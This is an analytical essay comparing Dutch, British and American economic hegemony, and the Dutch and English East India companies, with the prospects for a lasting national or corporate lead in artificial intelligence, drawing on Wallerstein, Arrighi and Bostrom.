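# Dutch, British and American hegemony as a precedent for a lasting lead in AI

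## What counts as a hegemon, and what would count as a decisive AI lead

Three states have led the capitalist world economy in turn: the Dutch Republic in the seventeenth century, Britain in the nineteenth and the United States in the twentieth. The list comes from Immanuel Wallerstein (1930–2019), the American sociologist who founded world-systems analysis, a school that treats many trading countries as a single system with a single history. Giovanni Arrighi (1937–2009), an Italian scholar of the same school, gave a related account with different dates and a different mechanism. Both called the leading state a hegemon, and both held that every earlier hegemon had lost its position and that the United States had begun to lose its own.

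The United States now leads in artificial intelligence, and a good deal of policy rests on guesses about how long that will last. If rivals caught up with the Dutch, the British and the Americans, they may also catch up with whoever leads in AI, at least for some kinds of lead. But the word "lead" covers very different things. Around 1650 a Dutch shipowner could undercut competitors across Europe, though the Dutch could not have conquered the continent. Some people who write about AI have in mind a lead that would allow conquest, or something close to it.

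### Wallerstein's hegemon

*The World-System(s)* (Khutkyy and Chase-Dunn, 2016) summarises Wallerstein's idea of a world-economy as one division of labour with many political authorities inside it. People in different states depend on one another's goods, but no single government rules them all. A world-empire also has one division of labour, but it has a single political authority. In both terms, "world" means a more or less self-sufficient whole, which may be much smaller than the Earth. The modern world-economy took shape in the sixteenth century, with Europe at its centre, and has contained many sovereign states ever since.

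Rivalry among several strong states is normal, and hegemony is the exception. In 1979 Wallerstein and Terence Hopkins described hegemony as a period when one state surpasses all others in military strength and in the efficiency of its production, commerce and finance. Wallerstein's 1983 essay, *The Three Instances of Hegemony in the History of the Capitalist World-Economy*, defines it more sharply, as rivalry between the great powers so unbalanced that "one power can largely impose its rules and its wishes", at least by veto. The definition is quoted in Joshua Goldstein's 1988 survey, *The War/Hegemony Debate 2*.

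A state meets the economic test for hegemony when its firms are so much more efficient than all others that they can outbid competitors even in the competitors' home countries, and can do so in farming and manufacture, commerce, and finance during the same years. Being the richest country or having the biggest navy is not enough. Boswell's *American World Empire or Declining Hegemony* (2004) explicitly distinguishes hegemony, in which the rest of the world depends on a state's growth, from leadership, which is mainly military and rests on weapons with global reach and a wide margin over the next rival. Wallerstein's *World-Systems Analysis* (2004) adds some political criteria to the economic test. A hegemon sets the rules for dealings between states, supplies the language in which people discuss the world, and gets its way with very little use of its considerable force.

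According to the 1983 essay, each hegemon took the lead in production first, then in commerce, then in finance, and lost those leads in the same order. Hegemony is the short period when a country holds all three. Better workshops give a country's merchants more to sell, and the merchants' profits fund its banks. So a country whose banks still dominate the world may have lost its hegemony long ago, when other countries' factories caught up with its own.

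In 1979 Hopkins and Wallerstein argued that a hegemon loses its lead in production because competitors copy its techniques and because wages in its most advanced industries keep rising, as employers there make concessions to keep output high. Wallerstein later added that the position itself is a burden. A state becomes hegemonic by concentrating on efficient production, but to remain hegemonic it has to take on a political and military role, which is expensive and makes enemies, while other states go on improving their industries. As its economic lead shrinks, so does its political influence, until it has to use the army it once needed only to mention. Others see this as weakness, and the expense weakens the hegemon further.

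On this argument, a hegemon can lose its lead without blundering, which makes the argument attractive as a basis for forecasting. But it assumes that rivals copy technology faster than the leader invents it, so it might not apply to a leader whose technology sped up invention itself.

Wallerstein dated the three hegemonies more than once. His 1983 essay gives rough outer limits. The prologue to the 2011 edition of *The Modern World-System II*, quoted in the P2P Foundation's *Immanuel Wallerstein on the Cycle of Hegemony*, gives much shorter periods. The lengths in brackets are the end date minus the start date.

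| Hegemon | War before it | Dates in the 1983 essay | Dates in the 2011 prologue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch Republic (United Provinces) | 1618–48 | 1625–72 (47 years) | 1648–1660s (12 to 21 years) |
| Britain (United Kingdom) | 1792–1815 | 1815–73 (58 years) | 1815–48, "perhaps a little longer" (33 years or more) |
| United States | 1914–45 | 1945–67 (22 years) | 1945–1967/73 (22 to 28 years) |

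The average falls from about 42 years to somewhere between 22 and 27. Part of the change looks like tidying. In the 1983 dates the Dutch are already hegemonic in 1625, only seven years into the thirty-year war that is supposed to have secured their hegemony, and the later dates wait for the peace. Britain's end date is another matter, since it moves by a quarter of a century. American dates hardly move at all, and Wallerstein (2003), in *Entering Global Anarchy*, had already given 1967–73 as the end of the American peak. Anyone who wants to know how long hegemony lasts therefore has to reckon with an author who nearly halved the answer without adding or dropping a case. (Other scholars change the cases too: George Modelski, a political scientist, starts with Portugal and counts Britain twice.)

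Hegemony is uncommon on both datings. On the longer one, some state was hegemonic for 127 of the 342 years from 1625 to 1967, and on the shorter one for between a fifth and a quarter of the time since 1648. In Wallerstein's scheme, two contenders emerge while the hegemon slowly weakens, a balance of power follows, and the contest becomes a general war of about thirty years. The winner becomes the next hegemon, with the old one as its junior partner. By the 1983 dates, 143 years passed between the end of Dutch hegemony and the start of British, and 72 between British and American, so a leader can lose hegemony without another state gaining it for generations. The scheme is also a poor guide to which state will gain it. In 1983 Wallerstein's contenders to succeed the United States were Japan and western Europe.

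### Why no hegemon became an empire

Wallerstein counts three serious attempts to build a world-empire in the last five hundred years, by the Habsburg emperor Charles V in the sixteenth century, by Napoleon and by Hitler. All three failed, and none was made by a hegemonic state, though a state that could impose its wishes on everyone might be expected to go further and rule them. In each of the thirty-year wars, one alliance formed around the would-be empire and the opposing alliance formed around the future hegemon.

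His explanation is that capitalists want to accumulate capital without limit, and a government over the whole system could override that aim. So the most important firms eventually turn against any state that seems set on becoming such a government. A hegemon suits them much better because it keeps order and leaves the other states standing, which is especially useful to firms with friends in its government. Khutkyy and Chase-Dunn write that where many states compete, a company can play one against another for better terms. *Global Political Sociology and World-Systems*, a paper from the same research institute in California, identifies the movement of capital between countries as the obstacle to a world-empire.

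The evidence that would-be emperors fail because firms move their money elsewhere is thin. Three failed attempts fit that explanation, but they also fit a simpler one, in which frightened neighbours unite and defeat the conqueror. Which explanation is right matters for AI. If firms stop would-be emperors, they can do so only while they are independent of them and have somewhere else to take their money. A company that itself held overwhelming AI capability would not face that obstacle, and nor would a state that no longer needed private capital. If coalitions stop would-be emperors, they can do so only while their members can gather enough strength, and the strength that was enough against Napoleon might be far too little against an opponent with much better machines.

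In *Contemporary Intra-Core Relations and World Systems Theory* (2004), Gowan accepts Wallerstein's account of why capitalist states come into conflict but doubts the cycle of hegemonies. Gowan argues that the three hegemons look like a series because Wallerstein and his colleagues define hegemony so narrowly, as dominance in the most sophisticated capital-intensive products. This definition hides large differences. Nineteenth-century Britain never tried to abolish the balance of power in Europe and only wanted to stop any one state from dominating the continent. After 1945 the United States did suppress the balance of power among the rich states, by tying each of them to Washington in its own security alliance. A hegemon with that political reach might use it to restore its economic position without a war, and so not decline as the cycle predicts. Gowan also questions whether Wallerstein's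 school has shown that a world-empire is impossible. At the least, purely economic criteria can show a state in decline while it keeps or even extends its political control.

### Arrighi's cycles

Arrighi (2005), in *Hegemony Unravelling—2*, keeps the sequence of Dutch, British and American hegemony but builds it from systemic cycles of accumulation. He starts from Marx's formula M–C–M′, in which an investor turns money (M) into commodities (C), including materials and labour, and ends with more money (M′). He applies the formula to the whole system over a century or more. In the M–C phase, which he calls material expansion, capital flows into trade and production. In the C–M′ phase, financial expansion, it moves out of goods and earns its return through financial deals. The two phases together make one cycle.

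A cycle begins when a group of governments and businesses creates a wider or deeper division of labour. Returns are good, owners usually reinvest their profits, and the main commercial centres help one another grow. Eventually owners accumulate more profit than they can invest in trading goods without lowering margins. Firms move into one another's territory, competition becomes fierce, and owners keep more of their money liquid. The leading centre then switches from production to finance. Arrighi calls this switch the centre's signal crisis, the sign that it is past its peak.

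The old leader then enjoys a belle époque, a real but temporary recovery of wealth and power, because it is better placed than anyone to lend to all the governments and businesses that are now short of cash. Arrighi borrows the historian Fernand Braudel's image of financial expansion as "a sign of autumn". Lending on this scale moves purchasing power towards people who prefer to hold their wealth as money, which makes the glut of capital worse, and it embitters those who pay. Rivalry between states sharpens, which helps the old leader at first because competing governments need to borrow. The rivalry then turns into major war, and the old leader has generally lost out to a newcomer that can organise trade and production on a larger scale. Arrighi calls the collapse of the old order the terminal crisis.

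The old centres also helped to finance their successors. Dutch capital moved to Britain, and British capital to the United States, long before the wars that decided which power would lead. For a while this strengthened the lenders, because interest and profits flowed home. War reversed the relation between creditor and debtor. Britain bought back its national debt from the Dutch partly with plunder from India, and in the twentieth century it needed far more American arms, food and raw materials than it could pay for out of current income.

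Arrighi finds four of these cycles. The Dutch one runs from the late sixteenth century to the late eighteenth, the British from the mid eighteenth to the early twentieth, and the American from the late nineteenth onwards. The earliest, the Genoese–Iberian cycle, runs from the fifteenth century to the early seventeenth and was led by a scattered community of merchants and bankers from the city-state of Genoa. Around 1560 the foremost of them began to give up commerce, and for about seventy years they ran European finance so discreetly that historians long failed to notice. This business network led the accumulation of capital without a great state of its own. Arrighi does not count Genoa as a hegemon. Like Wallerstein, he lists only the Dutch, the British and the Americans.

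The cycles are far longer than Wallerstein's hegemonies because they overlap and include both rise and decline. The Dutch lead lasted perhaps fifteen years, 47 years, or most of two centuries, depending on the author and the edition.

Arrighi also defines the leader differently. He names each cycle after a complex of governmental and business agencies, and he points out that none of the four was an ordinary nation-state. Genoa and the United Provinces were something less, while Britain, with its empire, and the United States, with its transnational corporations and military bases, were something more.

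In *The Three Hegemonies of Historical Capitalism*, Arrighi applies Antonio Gramsci's concept of hegemony to relations between states. Gramsci, an Italian Marxist, used the word to explain how a ruling class governs largely by consent. A hegemonic state can make others comply, as any dominant state can, but it also leads them because their governments believe, with some reason, that following it serves their own interests. By this standard, technical superiority in AI would not be enough to make a country a hegemon. If everybody feared its AI systems and nobody trusted them, it would only be dominant.

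### Decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses a much stronger notion. In *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines that far exceed human intellectual ability, he asks whether one AI project might get so far ahead of the rest that it gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages great enough to let it achieve complete world domination.

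Wallerstein's hegemon has much less power than the holder of a decisive strategic advantage would have. A hegemon's rivals remain sovereign, so they can refuse its demands, arm themselves, form alliances and copy it, and in time they do. "Omnipotence does not exist within the interstate system," Wallerstein wrote in 1983. The holder of a decisive strategic advantage could abolish that system. If it did, the result would be what Wallerstein calls a world-empire and Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. The historical figures to compare with such a holder are therefore Charles V, Napoleon and Hitler, who tried to achieve something like this and failed.

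Hegemony and a decisive strategic advantage are also recognised in different ways. Hegemony is a matter of performance, which a historian can measure by counting ships, exports and loans. A decisive strategic advantage depends on what its holder could do if it tried, so an actor might have one and never use it, or might be confident of having one and be wrong.

For forecasting, the most important difference between a hegemon and the holder of a decisive strategic advantage is how their leads could end. Hegemons lose their lead because rivals keep copying and improving. The holder of a decisive strategic advantage could forbid copying and enforce the ban. The length of Dutch or British hegemony would then be no guide to how long such a lead would last, because the process that ended the earlier leads would have stopped.

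Smaller leads than that are possible. In 2016 Khutkyy and Chase-Dunn listed artificial intelligence among the new technologies that give companies and states a considerable advantage. They write that whoever controls such a technology earns technological rents, the extra profit of a temporary monopoly, until the innovation spreads to competitors. Having the best AI model for a year is a lead of this modest kind. AI hegemony in Wallerstein's sense would require much more. The leading country would have to turn its better models into cheaper and better production across the economy, and into a matching lead in trade and finance, until its firms won business inside rival countries. The economist Tobias Sytsma describes a still greater lead, a decisive economic advantage, which reinforces itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance. Bostrom's idea is the most extreme of these.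 The closest real example is probably the four years from 1945 when only the United States had the atomic bomb.

### Three questions in one

People who ask who will "win" in AI are usually asking three questions, and the historical record bears on each differently.

The Dutch, British and American hegemonies are little help in judging whether anyone will hold a decisive AI lead at all, because Wallerstein picked them for having succeeded. We can learn something from them about how hegemonies end, but not how often a promising leader fails to become a hegemon. The record does show that there was no hegemon for most of the time it covers, and that no world-empire has succeeded since the sixteenth century.

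A decisive AI lead could belong to a state or a firm. Wallerstein's theory cannot settle which, because it allows only states to be hegemons, while firms profit from them, rely on them and try to escape them. Arrighi leaves more room for firms, because his account includes complexes of government and business as well as Genoese bankers. The question has practical importance for AI because private companies build the leading systems and a government can tax, regulate, hire or seize those companies. A state could easily have the lead that matters for war while a firm has the lead that matters for profit.

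Finally, how long a lead lasts depends on what counts as its end. A technological lead ends when a follower reaches the same level, and one can measure the lag in months or years. A market lead can last longer. In Wallerstein's sequence, a hegemon loses its lead in production before its lead in commerce and finance, so a country might keep its AI customers and investors for a good while after rivals matched its models.

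## The Dutch Republic, from the 1620s to the 1670s

In 1600 the seven provinces of the northern Netherlands had about 1.5 million inhabitants, while Spain, from which they were fighting for independence, had 10 million. The provinces had formed a union only in 1579, and Spain did not recognise the new state until 1648. By then Dutch merchants had been the leading sea traders in Europe for decades. The sociologist Julia Adams, in *Trading States, Trading Places*, calls the Dutch rise startling at first glance.

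### Fish, cloth and cheap ships

The Dutch rise began with herring. By the 1420s the fish had moved their spawning grounds from the coast of southern Sweden to the North Sea, according to lecture slides from the University of Toronto. This helped the Dutch and hurt the Hanseatic League, an alliance of German trading towns that drew much of its strength from herring and salt. The Dutch fished from busses, boats with room to gut and salt the catch on board. They sold the herring in the Baltic and bought grain there, because it grew poorly in Dutch soil, and soon they were supplying grain to the rest of western Europe.

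Imported grain left Dutch farmers free to grow crops for industry, including dyes, which they produced more cheaply than anyone else. Merchants brought in English cloth, dyed it and sold it abroad at twice the value. Goldstein's *Continuity and Change*, citing Wallerstein, reports that Dutch industrial output, most of it textiles, grew fivefold between 1584 and 1664. War also helped, because when Spanish troops took Antwerp, until then the great port of the region, many of its merchants moved north with their money, customers and skills. Amsterdam grew from 50,000 people to 200,000 between 1600 and 1650.

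The Dutch also had an advantage in ships, the best known being the fluyt, a big, slow, nearly flat-bottomed freighter that held a great deal of cargo and needed few sailors. Other countries gave their merchant ships tapered hulls so that they could outrun pirates. Pirates had little use for grain or timber, so Dutch builders could save money by making slower ships. Their yards used machinery and standard parts, and at full capacity the yards at Saardam, near Amsterdam, could build a warship every week. According to a French report of 1696, a Dutch ship of 250 to 400 tons had a crew of twelve to eighteen, while a similar French ship needed eighteen to twenty-five. Cheap ships won the Dutch the Baltic trade, which brought cheap timber for more ships, a process Wallerstein calls a "circular reinforcement of advantage".

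The Dutch had begun as followers in shipbuilding. The historian Richard Unger writes in *Dutch Shipbuilding in the Golden Age* that fifteenth-century Dutch shipwrights were far behind their German rivals, and that the Netherlands had to import the full-rigged ship from southern Europe. In 1439 Duke Philip the Good of Burgundy, who ruled much of the Low Countries, brought Portuguese craftsmen to Brussels to build one vessel. By 1460, Unger recounts in *Portuguese Shipbuilding & Low Countries Practices*, local yards were copying the Portuguese method of setting up the frame first and adding the planks afterwards, and they altered it to suit their own shallow harbours and bulky cargoes. By 1600, about 160 years after Philip brought in the Portuguese, Dutch yards dominated the market, with customers from Riga to Venice.

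### Grain, warehouses and credit

Dutch ships already carried 60 per cent of Baltic trade in the sixteenth century. Dutch merchants called the grain business the "mother trade", and it gave them leverage even over their enemies. Spain repeatedly lifted its embargo on Dutch grain during their war because it needed the food, and it paid in American silver. The Dutch East India Company, founded in 1602, spent that silver on Asian spices.

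At its height the Dutch merchant fleet had about 50,000 sailors and 6,000 ships, as many as all other European fleets combined. Amsterdam became an entrepôt, a port that stores goods from elsewhere and sells them on, and its exchange set the price of grain for Europe. In 1609 the city founded the Bank of Amsterdam, where merchants could keep accounts and settle debts without carrying coin. The Dutch could also borrow cheaply. The London merchant Josiah Child complained in 1668 that they paid 3 per cent interest in peacetime and 4 per cent in war, while English law let lenders charge up to 6.

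*Dutch Hegemony* (Misra and Boswell, 1997) argues that trade came before production in the Dutch Republic, and that shipyards, cloth works and banks grew up to serve it. This reverses the first two steps of Wallerstein's sequence of production, commerce and finance, which the Dutch case seems to fit. The Dutch made most of their money by selling goods that others had made, and the fluyt was worth building only because Dutch merchants already had safe routes and bulky cargoes. The paper cites the historian Jonathan Israel, who denies that the fluyt's design depended on advanced techniques that other shipwrights lacked. If Israel is right, rivals could have learned Dutch shipbuilding and still been unable to match Dutch freight rates.

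### Spies, tariffs and war

Rivals tried to learn Dutch shipbuilding. They bought or captured Dutch ships, and several governments hired Dutch shipwrights to teach their own. Between 1669 and 1671 Jean-Baptiste Colbert, Louis XIV's finance minister, sent three agents, including his son, to study foreign shipyards, and they returned with long reports and sketches of Dutch methods. Nørlund Christensen's *Maritime Connections Across the North Sea* shows from Amsterdam's archives that sailors from Norway, Denmark and Sweden also learned their trade on Dutch ships and later formed the core of their countries' navies and merchant fleets, especially in the eighteenth century.

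The French report on crew sizes, however, dates from a quarter of a century after Colbert's agents came home, and it still describes a Dutch ship as needing about a third fewer men. This suggests that good drawings were not enough to close the gap, though Colbert may have cared more about warships than freighters.

Governments could hurt the Dutch faster by closing markets to them. In 1651 England passed the first of its Navigation Acts, which barred third-country ships from carrying imports to England. The two countries went to war in 1652 and had fought three wars by 1674. Asked for the reason, an English general answered, "What we want is more of the trade the Dutch now have."

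At first, Dutch carriers were so much cheaper than everyone else that a country that taxed them lost more than it gained, and any trade it took from them might go to England. After the second Anglo-Dutch war ended in 1667 without a clear winner, England was less likely to gain that trade, and France and Sweden began trade wars of their own. By that year Portugal also had policies against Dutch commerce. The Dutch had given up Brazil to the Portuguese in 1661 and lost their North American colony to the English in 1664. In 1672 France invaded by land while England attacked by sea, and the Republic barely survived.

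Goldstein finds the speed of this military decline easy to explain. In 1648 the Dutch looked strong partly because the other powers were exhausted. Spain and Austria had lost the Thirty Years' War, England was in the middle of a civil war, and France was still fighting Spain. The neighbours recovered, and a country of under two million people could not pay for the armies and fleets that great powers now needed. The Republic still kept fighting France in successive coalitions, and the last of these wars left it a minor power in 1713.

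Dutch industry declined next. By the late seventeenth century the cloth industry was struggling because it was based in towns with high wages and taxes, while competitors elsewhere had moved their looms to the countryside. Shipbuilding shrank in the same decades, while English yards were expanding.

Dutch trade held up much longer than Dutch military power. The value of goods arriving in Amsterdam from the East Indies nearly quadrupled between the middle of the seventeenth century and the middle of the eighteenth. Military weakness even helped trade for a time, since Britain and France now concentrated on each other. During the Seven Years' War of 1755–63, the neutral Dutch made a fortune by taking over French trade routes in America.

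Finance was the last Dutch strength to decline. Arrighi follows Braudel in dating the financial turn to about 1740, when the Dutch withdrew from commerce to become "the bankers of Europe". Much of their money went to England, the rival that was replacing them. By 1782 Dutch investors had 280 million florins there, against 425 million at home. Three credit crises between 1763 and 1783 badly damaged Dutch finance. Goldstein puts the financial decline perhaps a century after the military one, and about as much time passed between the first serious trouble in the cloth towns and the credit crises. A Dutch investor could still be very comfortable in 1750, although the country's industries had been losing ground for two generations.

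### Counting ships

Wallerstein gave many economic facts as evidence for Dutch hegemony but no continuous series comparing the Dutch with their rivals. Misra and Boswell built one. They measured the three most important long-distance trades of the time, the Baltic, the Asian and the Atlantic, in ship passages per decade from 1550 to 1749. For the Atlantic, they calculated how many voyages were needed to carry the slaves, sugar and tobacco traded. They compared the Dutch with England, France, Spain and Portugal, and included the other Baltic countries in the total to avoid overstating the Dutch share. They counted a country as dominant if it had more than half of all passages and at least twice as many as its nearest competitor.

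The measure of military strength was an existing index of sea power, which the political scientists George Modelski and William Thompson compiled by counting each country's most advanced warships.

| Test | When the Dutch met it |
|---|---|
| More than half of the leading trades | 1610s to 1660s |
| At least twice the trade of the nearest rival | 1550 to 1700, only just after 1660 |
| Largest trader of all | until 1710 |
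| More than half of all sea power | about 1610 to 1640 |
| At least twice the sea power of the nearest rival | about 1610 to 1649 |

The Dutch dominated trade for about sixty years and the sea for about thirty, though their naval lead was intermittent. They qualified as the dominant naval power every year from 1608 to 1619, but in only eight scattered years after that, up to 1642. Their lead in trade peaked later, in the 1650s, when they made almost thirteen passages for each one by their nearest rival. By the 1670s the ratio was below three to one.

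These numbers depend heavily on the Baltic, which had by far the most ships. A voyage from Danzig carrying rye counts as much as one from Java carrying pepper. To check the effect of this, Misra and Boswell gave Asian voyages triple weight and Atlantic voyages double, partly because lenders charged twice as much interest on ships bound for West Africa or the Caribbean as on ships bound for the Baltic. The Dutch share then falls below half in some decades, though never below 45 per cent, and the dates hardly change. A harder problem is that the rule for counting Baltic voyages changes in 1650, from all ships to loaded ships sailing east. The series also peaks then, so the change in counting may explain part of the thirteen-to-one figure.

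Their dates for hegemony cover a much shorter period than the sixty years in their data. They treat predominance in trade and war, which the Dutch had from 1609, as a precondition. They date hegemony itself from 1648, when the Peace of Westphalia set rules for relations between states that suited the Dutch particularly well. They end it in 1667 because by then the Dutch had lost Brazil and North America, and with them a share in the fastest-growing trades. That makes nineteen years, within the range of Wallerstein's later dating. Modelski and Thompson, who require naval supremacy, give 1609 to 1640, which overlaps Wallerstein's earlier dating by only fifteen years.

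### A hegemon that could not command

The case against Dutch hegemony is strong. Even Wallerstein conceded in 1984 that Holland was the "least plausibly" hegemonic of the three, because it had the least military power. One of the bloodiest wars in European history lasted through the first half of its supposed supremacy. The Dutch were close to their economic peak when England rejected their preferred rules of trade, and they fought three wars with England without getting it to accept them. They also failed to suppress an uprising of Portuguese colonists in Brazil. Patrick O'Brien, in *The Myth of Anglophone Succession*, argues that no state between ancient Rome and the United States of 1941 had dominated others by force and consent on anything like the American scale. He is writing about Britain, but if Britain fails this test, the Dutch Republic does too.

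The Dutch could still make others comply near home and where their trade depended on it. They intervened several times between Sweden and Denmark to keep the strait into the Baltic open, and they succeeded. They also kept the river Scheldt closed to shipping, in peace as well as war, so that Antwerp could not recover and compete with Amsterdam.

The geographer Peter Taylor (2002), in *Dutch Hegemony and Contemporary Globalization*, agrees that most people see the Republic as "the most unlikely of world hegemons" but considers it the most important one. He argues, more fully in Taylor (2005), that a hegemon should be judged by its "infra-structural power", the ability to set the pattern on which other societies then organise themselves, rather than by its overt power. In his account, the Dutch developed modern capitalism, a way of running a society around trade and profit that others could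 copy and that eventually displaced every alternative. Elements of it had existed elsewhere, but in the Netherlands it lasted and spread.

Taylor also questions whether the Republic was a state. He describes it as a region of 58 cities that shared a ring of fortifications and made decisions unanimously, with no authority that could overrule them. Amsterdam was by far the richest, but in 1630 Haarlem and Leiden blocked the truce it wanted with Spain. His earlier essay, *Ten Years That Shook the World?*, had described the Republic as a state that combined the economic policies of a city-state with the protection of a territorial one. By 2005 he had dropped the word "state" for the period before 1672. He writes that the French invasion that year forced the cities to become a real state, and that they failed as one.

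Taylor explains why the Dutch matter, but he does so by changing what hegemony means. For him a leader is hegemonic because others copy it, whereas for Wallerstein copying brings the leader down. England and France imitated the Dutch to take their trade, which made the Dutch more hegemonic by Taylor's definition and less so by Wallerstein's. To measure how long a lead lasts, we need Wallerstein's definition, or simply the ship counts. Taylor's point about the cities is more useful here, because it suggests that a loose but well-defended network of merchants can lead a world-economy for decades without a government strong enough to overrule any of them.

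### How long the technical lead lasted

The usual order of decline implies that a leading power loses its technological lead first, so the Dutch should have lost theirs before their lead in trade. The evidence is mixed. According to Unger, Portugal set the standard in shipbuilding until about 1550, and the Dutch set it for the next century and a half. Their lead in shipbuilding therefore ended around 1700, about a decade before England overtook them in trade in 1710, which only narrowly fits the usual order.

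Technology as a whole does not fit. Karel Davids, who wrote a history of Dutch technological leadership, found that it began to peak only in the late seventeenth century, when the economy was already in decline, and then continued for another century. Organizations and Markets' *Dutch Treat* (2009) quotes a review of the book that points to the Zaan district, across the water from Amsterdam, where windmills powered hundreds of industries. The economist Angus Maddison's estimates point the same way. Goldstein, in *History*, reports that they make the Netherlands the leading country in output per hour worked until the 1780s. (Output per hour is a loose guide to technique, since a country full of bankers can also score well on it.)

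The Dutch led in shipbuilding for about a century and a half, although rivals tried hard to copy them, and in technique generally until late in the eighteenth century. The shipbuilding lead alone lasted about three times as long as the longest estimate of Dutch hegemony, Wallerstein's 47 years. Most foreigners were still behind in technology when the Dutch lost their position to neighbours with more people, more soldiers and the power to close their ports.

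Dutch technique was at its best in the years when Dutch power was collapsing, and for forecasting AI that mismatch matters more than how many years the technical lead lasted. It is little reassurance to a country that expects better technology to keep it powerful. The Dutch figures also look more like an upper limit than an estimate of how long a technical lead in AI would last by itself. In the seventeenth century, shipwrights and sailors carried technical knowledge in their heads, and a follower also needed Baltic timber and cheap credit to use it. An AI model's trained parameters are a file, which a rival can copy in an afternoon if it gets hold of them, although the chips and electricity to run them are harder to get.

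## The Dutch and English East India Companies as firms with the powers of states

Wallerstein and Arrighi list only states as hegemons, so their cases don't show what happens when a firm gets far ahead. The Dutch and English East India companies give some idea. Private investors owned them, but they fought wars, signed treaties, governed territory and coined money. The English company eventually ruled far more people than lived in Britain. Phillips and Sharman (2020), in *Company-states and the creation of the global international system*, call such firms company-states.

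### Charters and capital

The English company received its charter from the Crown in 1600. Two years later, the Dutch government formed a company by merging several smaller ones and gave it a monopoly on Dutch trade from the Cape of Good Hope east to the Strait of Magellan, covering all of the Indian and Pacific oceans. The Dutch charter also allowed the company to build a navy, raise an army, make war and peace, annex land and run colonies.

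The English company gained its powers more slowly. *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* (Srivastava, 2022) traces them through successive charters. At first the company could punish offenders and make laws that did not conflict with England's. From 1661 it could raise its own forces and make peace with non-Christian rulers. In 1669 Charles II handed it Bombay, which was part of his wife's dowry, and from 1677 it could mint money. A monopoly was the cheapest reward a ruler could offer investors who took the risks of such ventures.

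Merchants in long-distance trade had usually pooled their money for one voyage and shared the proceeds when the ships came home. A wreck or a fall in the price of pepper could ruin them. The Dutch company kept its investors' money in one fund for all its voyages, so it could survive a bad voyage and wait for better prices. The English company began with a separate fund for each voyage and almost went out of business in the second quarter of the seventeenth century. It adopted permanent capital in 1657.

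### Force as a business expense

*Chaos and Governance in the Modern World System* (Arrighi and Silver, 1999) explains why governments gave companies so much power. Its chapter on business, by Arrighi, Kenneth Barr and Shuji Hisaeda, argues that European states were still weak in the seventeenth century and let companies fight for Asian trade because doing it themselves would have been too risky or too expensive. The arrangement lasted as long as the companies did the job better and more cheaply than governments could. Adam Smith thought such companies burdensome or useless in the long run, but he conceded that they may have made, at their own expense, an experiment that a state would have thought imprudent.

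Most merchants had to buy protection against pirates and hostile rulers or go without. The companies protected themselves, which was cheaper and more reliable, and they also used their ships and soldiers against competitors. The Dutch company wanted the fine spices of what is now Indonesia. These were plentiful, and another buyer would only have raised prices there and glutted the European market, so the company set out to control every main source of supply. An early governor-general held that "trade without war or war without trade cannot be maintained". From its headquarters at Batavia, now Jakarta, the company annexed the Spice Islands one after another and enslaved their people.

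The main loser was a state, Portugal, whose king owned its Asian possessions. He used force there mainly to collect tribute, which raised the cost of Portugal's own trade. Officials served three-year terms, had no stake in the king's revenue and often stole it, leaving too little money for defence. The Dutch company took Malacca and the Spice Islands from the Portuguese in the first half of the seventeenth century, and Ceylon soon afterwards.

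The same kind of company did badly in the Atlantic. The Dutch West India Company, founded in 1621, held half of Portuguese Brazil from 1630 to 1653 and then lost it. It turned to the slave trade but did little better. Forts could not keep competitors off the West African coast, and the French and English governments gave in to merchants and planters who wanted open trade. In the East Indies, by contrast, a company could seize the places its goods came from.

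Several kings also had little success copying the East India companies, because they insisted on keeping control. The French crown promised investors a monopoly, secure capital and a say in management, but according to Phillips and Sharman it broke all three promises. The Dutch and English companies were therefore exceptions among many failures. We can learn from them how a very successful company of this kind ends, but little about the odds of becoming one.

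### How large they grew

In the seventeenth century the Dutch company had the strongest navy between East Africa and the Americas. Fair Observer's *Corporate Power From Armies and Cannons to AI* lists 150 ships, 40 large warships, 50,000 employees and 10,000 soldiers for the company, but gives no date for these figures. By the late eighteenth century its governor in Batavia ruled more people than lived in the Netherlands.

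The English company grew much larger. In 1769 Robert Clive, the soldier who had conquered Bengal for it, told Parliament that the company had twenty million subjects, an income of five to six million pounds a year and an army of 50,000. Clive had reason to exaggerate. Srivastava estimates that the company began taxing ten million people in Bengal in 1765, which was still twice England's population. By 1800 the company ruled about a fifth of the world's people and had a larger army than England's. A column in ThePrint puts that army at some 260,000 men, about twice the size of Britain's.

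### How the Dutch company lost its lead

The Dutch company held off the English in Asia for more than a century, so its lead outlasted the Republic's hegemony by roughly fifty to seventy years. The English eventually overtook it without winning the spice trade. According to Arrighi and his co-authors, the English company made do with its second choice, Indian cloth. Weavers worked all over the subcontinent, so nobody could corner cloth as the Dutch had cornered spices, and profit margins were thin. The English company made up for this by selling more, and to buy enough cloth it built a denser network of trading posts and agents than any European company before it. In 1709 it merged with an English rival, and within ten years it was emerging from the Dutch company's shadow.

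Then the Mughal empire, which had ruled most of India, began to break up. The English company trained Indian soldiers in European tactics, won Bengal at the Battle of Plassey in 1757, and in 1765 gained the right to collect the province's taxes. Trade in India had been less profitable than in the Spice Islands, but India had far more people to tax, and taxes soon mattered more to the company than trade.

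The English company's rise owed little to copying the Dutch. The Dutch had taken the most profitable business and left the English a less profitable one, which turned out to support a much greater power. Measuring how far the English lagged in spices would not have revealed this.

### How the two states took their power back

For most of the eighteenth century the Dutch company spent more on governing its territories than it earned from trade. The English company drove it out of Ceylon in 1795–96. By the end of the decade the Dutch company was bankrupt, and in 1799 the Dutch state dissolved it and took over its possessions, which became a colonial empire under direct government rule.

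The British state began to intervene in the English company while it was still expanding, and the process took 91 years. In 1767 Parliament opened an inquiry into who was entitled to Bengal's revenue, which the company ended by promising to pay £400,000 a year. Within three years the company could not pay, because of wars, corruption and the loss of its American tea trade to Dutch smugglers. The prime minister, Lord North, offered a rescue of £1.5 million in return for a say in the government of India. The directors said they would rather refuse the money than accept Parliament's terms. They had allies in Parliament, and North backed away from the question of who owned Bengal. The act of 1773 made Warren Hastings governor-general, but the company kept a majority on his council.

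Parliament found its new powers hard to use. In 1782 it called on the directors to dismiss Hastings. They agreed in August but changed their minds in October, when Hastings was gaining ground in a war. An act of 1784 gave six government commissioners joint control of India with the directors and forbade schemes of conquest, yet the company went to war with the kingdom of Mysore in 1789 and again in 1798. The politician Edmund Burke led the impeachment of Hastings, whose trial before the House of Lords lasted from 1788 to 1795 and ended in acquittal. But the trial publicised the company's violence and corruption and made further regulation easier.

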